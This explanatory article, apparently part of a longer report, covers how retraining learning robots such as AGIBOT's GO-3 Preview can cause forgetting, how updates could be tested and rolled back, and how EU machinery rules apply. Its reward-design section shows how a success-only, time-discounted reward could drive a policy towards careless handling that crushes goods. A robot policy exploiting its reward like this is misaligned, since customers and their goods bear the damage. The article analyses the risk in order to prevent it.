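An agent's imperfect runs can harm its later performance even if nobody turns them into rules. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) compared a driving agent that stored such runs with a version that stored only correct ones, and found that the first performed worse from the start. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) tracked wrong answers in conversational systems with long-term memory. Some persisted, while others faded and later returned, so a week without an error after a correction wouldn't prove that it was gone.

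### An old skill lost in retraining

If AGIBOT retrains the policy on a week of recordings that mostly show shelf restocking, the robot could get better at hanging bags but start tearing hot buns that it used to handle well. One set of weights produces all the robot's movements, so an adjustment that improves one job can make the robot worse at another, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*.

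In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured forgetting on real robot arms. They trained π0.5, the VLA behind AGIBOT's earlier fleet studies, on five one-armed tasks and five two-armed tasks. The table gives average scores out of 100, with credit for partial progress.

| How they trained the policy | One-armed tasks | Two-armed tasks |
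|---|---|---|
| A separate policy for each task | 86.9 | 88.0 |
| One policy, all five tasks together | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| One policy, one task after another | 31.4 | 38.3 |
| The same, with some old recordings mixed in | 97.2 | 97.2 |

Without old recordings, the policy ended up scoring zero at hanging a cup on a rack, its second task. A policy trained only on that task scored 97.5.

The remedy, called *experience replay*, needed little old data and little extra training. For the one-armed tasks, the researchers kept about 100 old recordings in total and used them for a fifth of the training steps, which made training about 20% longer. Even about ten recordings were enough to keep the average score on the earlier tasks from falling. But when the researchers used old recordings for only one training step in 20, scores on those tasks fell by 21 points. When they used them for half the steps,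 the policy learned new tasks less well.

Alternating between one-armed and two-armed tasks made forgetting worse. Training on a one-armed task taught the policy to keep the other arm still, which damaged skills that needed both. Zhu and colleagues had to raise the share of old recordings to 30% and include recordings of two-armed tasks twice as often. A week of one-armed fetching might similarly damage a shop robot's ability to hang a bag on a hidden hook, which takes both arms.

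The simulation study *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reached a similar conclusion after training two large models on ten tasks in sequence. On one set of tasks, when training used no old data, success on earlier tasks fell by an average of 70 percentage points for π0 and 75 for Nvidia's GR00T N1.5. With a fifth of the old data, the change was less than one point for either model. A little extra training also restored lost skills, so forgetting may be easy to repair if someone notices it and still has the recordings.

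An ordinary shop update is probably less dangerous than these experiments suggest, because each stage of the experiments introduced a different task. Another week of the same work should change the policy less. AGIBOT's researchers have also already used the remedy in SOP. The company hasn't disclosed whether Policy RSI, which retrains GO-3 Preview on deployment recordings, also uses it.

### A success measure that rewards carelessness

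Suppose a robot earns one point whenever a bag ends up on the right hook. One robot gently moves the neighbouring bags aside and takes 30 seconds. Another sweeps them out of the way, crushes two and finishes in 20 seconds. Both earn one point, so training doesn't favour the careful movement.

Training may even reward the careless run more. Learning while Deploying multiplies the reward by 0.9999 for each control step before success. At 30 steps per second, the careless 20-second run is worth 0.9999⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.94, and the 30-second run is worth 0.9999⁹⁰⁰, or about 0.91. Over thousands of attempts, that small difference could push the policy towards rough handling. GO-3 Preview may not use this reward, but with any learning method, a simple success mark would not record the damage.

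Zhu and colleagues used a better measure in their tests than plain success or failure. In a four-step task, the robot put two cola cans into a paper box. It lost half a point for each can it knocked over and half a point for badly crushing the box. A robot that placed both cans but badly crushed the box would score 3.5 out of 4, though its attempt would count as a complete success under a yes-or-no measure.

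The size of the penalty still matters. Placing a can earns a full point, so a policy trained on this score could gain by crushing the box whenever doing so let it place a can it would otherwise have missed. A much larger penalty might make the robot so cautious that it avoids difficult jobs.

The software also has to detect the damage. A camera can show a fallen bottle but not broken crisps inside a bag. Other harm depends on context. If the software counted only cleared tables, it would have given full credit to the cleaning robot that threw away a customer's food in November.

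### Checking an update before every robot gets it

The obvious precaution is to repeat a fixed set of jobs after every change, including jobs unrelated to the change, but this takes time. To have an 80% chance of noticing that success at one job had fallen from 95% to 85%, AGIBOT would need about 140 attempts with each version. For 20 jobs of five minutes each, six robots would need about 39 hours to test the new version. That might be reasonable for a policy update every two weeks, but not for a nightly change to the memory.

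Such a test is also weak evidence about rare accidents. Even if nobody were hurt in all 2,800 attempts, the true rate could still plausibly be one injury per 1,000 attempts.

A simulator can run many more attempts without breaking anything. AGIBOT upgraded its Genie Sim simulator in October to handle soft objects better and combined automatic evaluation with post-training in one set of tools, according to 第一财经's *智元升级Genie Sim仿真平台，攻克柔性仿真行业难题* (2026). The company reports a 96.7% correlation between simulated and real task performance, which may be the same comparison as the 0.97 in the RoboColiseum paper. It also lists simulated tests with changes in lighting and sensor noise.

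These tools should be good at catching a lost skill, because a large drop in the simulated score would probably mean a drop in real performance. They are less useful for predicting what happens when a child reaches past the robot's arm, unless the simulated shop includes children. AGIBOT hasn't said that a retrained policy must pass these tests before it goes to a customer.

The company could next install the update on a few robots and leave the others unchanged. At the livestream's average of about 12 tasks an hour, one robot would complete roughly 290 tasks in a day. If an update doubled the rate of dropped products from 5% to 10%, staff would see about 29 drops instead of 14. But if it caused an injury once in 10,000 tasks, there would be only about a 3% chance of that robot causing one on the first day.

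In AGIBOT's fleet research, Learning while Deploying, new weights typically reached the robots in under a minute, which left no time for a full set of test jobs. This made sense in an experiment where people could take over, but it would be a risky way to update robots working among customers.

If an update goes wrong, engineers need to be able to restore the old version. They have to save the weights, the written lessons and a record of which language model was used together, because each can affect the robot's behaviour. They should also record which lessons were active during each attempt, so that they can exclude recordings made under a bad lesson from the next round of training.

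AGIBOT has publicly described acceptance tests, automatic evaluation in simulation and tools for monitoring robots at work. It doesn't appear to have described a staged release or a way to restore an earlier version of GO-3 Preview. Both are common in other software, so AGIBOT may use them without mentioning them.

### Limits outside the learned policy

No set of tests will cover everything a learning robot might do. In Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026), Daniele Pucci, who runs the humanoid robot company, distinguishes between a machine that is clever on average and one that is safe in the worst case. A manufacturer can get closer to worst-case safety by adding a separate controller that limits force and speed regardless of the policy's output.

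Speed limits are effective because the energy of a moving arm depends on the square of its speed:

E = ½mv²

If the moving part has an effective mass of 4 kilograms, its kinetic energy is 2 joules at one metre per second and 0.5 joules at half that speed. The limit still works if the robot learns the wrong thing or receives faulty weights, as long as neither can change the controller. Yang and Xu's simulated arm had a similar safeguard against hitting the table.

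Halving the speed of every movement doubles the time the arm spends moving, so a shop might reduce speed only when someone is nearby. The robot then needs a reliable way to detect people. Speed limits also can't prevent every kind of harm, since a robot can hand a customer the wrong food or spill hot coffee while moving slowly.

Shanghai Observer reports that AGIBOT's G2 series uses compliant force control, which lets an arm give way on contact. IT之家 describes the heavier G2 Max as built to safety-regulation grade ("安规级") but doesn't name the standard. The robots in the shop were ordinary G2s. Neither article gives a maximum force or speed, or explains whether the learning software can change those limits.

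### What the law requires

In the European Union, Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 will replace the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Some older summaries give 14 January, but IBF Solutions lists 20 January as an official correction. The new rules apply directly in every member state (Murphy, 2026, *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*). Machines that reach the EU market before that date must comply with the old directive (Baker McKenzie, 2025). A learning robot sold in December 2026 could therefore keep changing for years after its maker assessed it under the 2006 rules.

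The Regulation lists two kinds of learning system as high-risk, according to the certification company Nemko: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and machines with such a system built in to perform a safety function. The manufacturer can't certify either kind itself and needs an assessment by an independent organisation known as a notified body.

Whether GO-3 Preview would need the independent assessment depends mainly on whether it performs a safety function. It probably would if it detected people and decided when to slow down, but it might not if it only hung bags while a fixed controller handled speed and stopping, however often AGIBOT retrained it. This gives manufacturers a legal reason, as well as a technical one, to keep safety functions outside the learned policy.

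Other requirements in the Regulation apply more widely. A manufacturer's risk assessment has to include hazards it can foresee from the machine's intended learning. The control system must keep a self-evolving machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. The Regulation also requires a log of new safety-software versions for five years after each upload. van der Zwaan (2026), a product officer at the software company Solid Sands, argues that manufacturers will have to check software continuously throughout a machine's life. His company has a commercial interest in such checks, but a single test before delivery is hard to defend for a robot that changes every night.

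The EU changed the arrangement in July 2026 with an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems will no longer apply separately to machinery. The European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. Until then, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act to help show that they comply. The machinery rules' own safety requirements still apply from January 2027, but the detailed AI requirements could arrive more than 18 months later.

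EU law doesn't cover the Shanghai store. In early 2026, China's industry ministry published a framework for humanoid robot and embodied intelligence standards. Safety and ethics is one of its six parts. Such a framework sets out which standards are needed, so manufacturers still depend on the individual standards for details such as how to retest a robot after an update.
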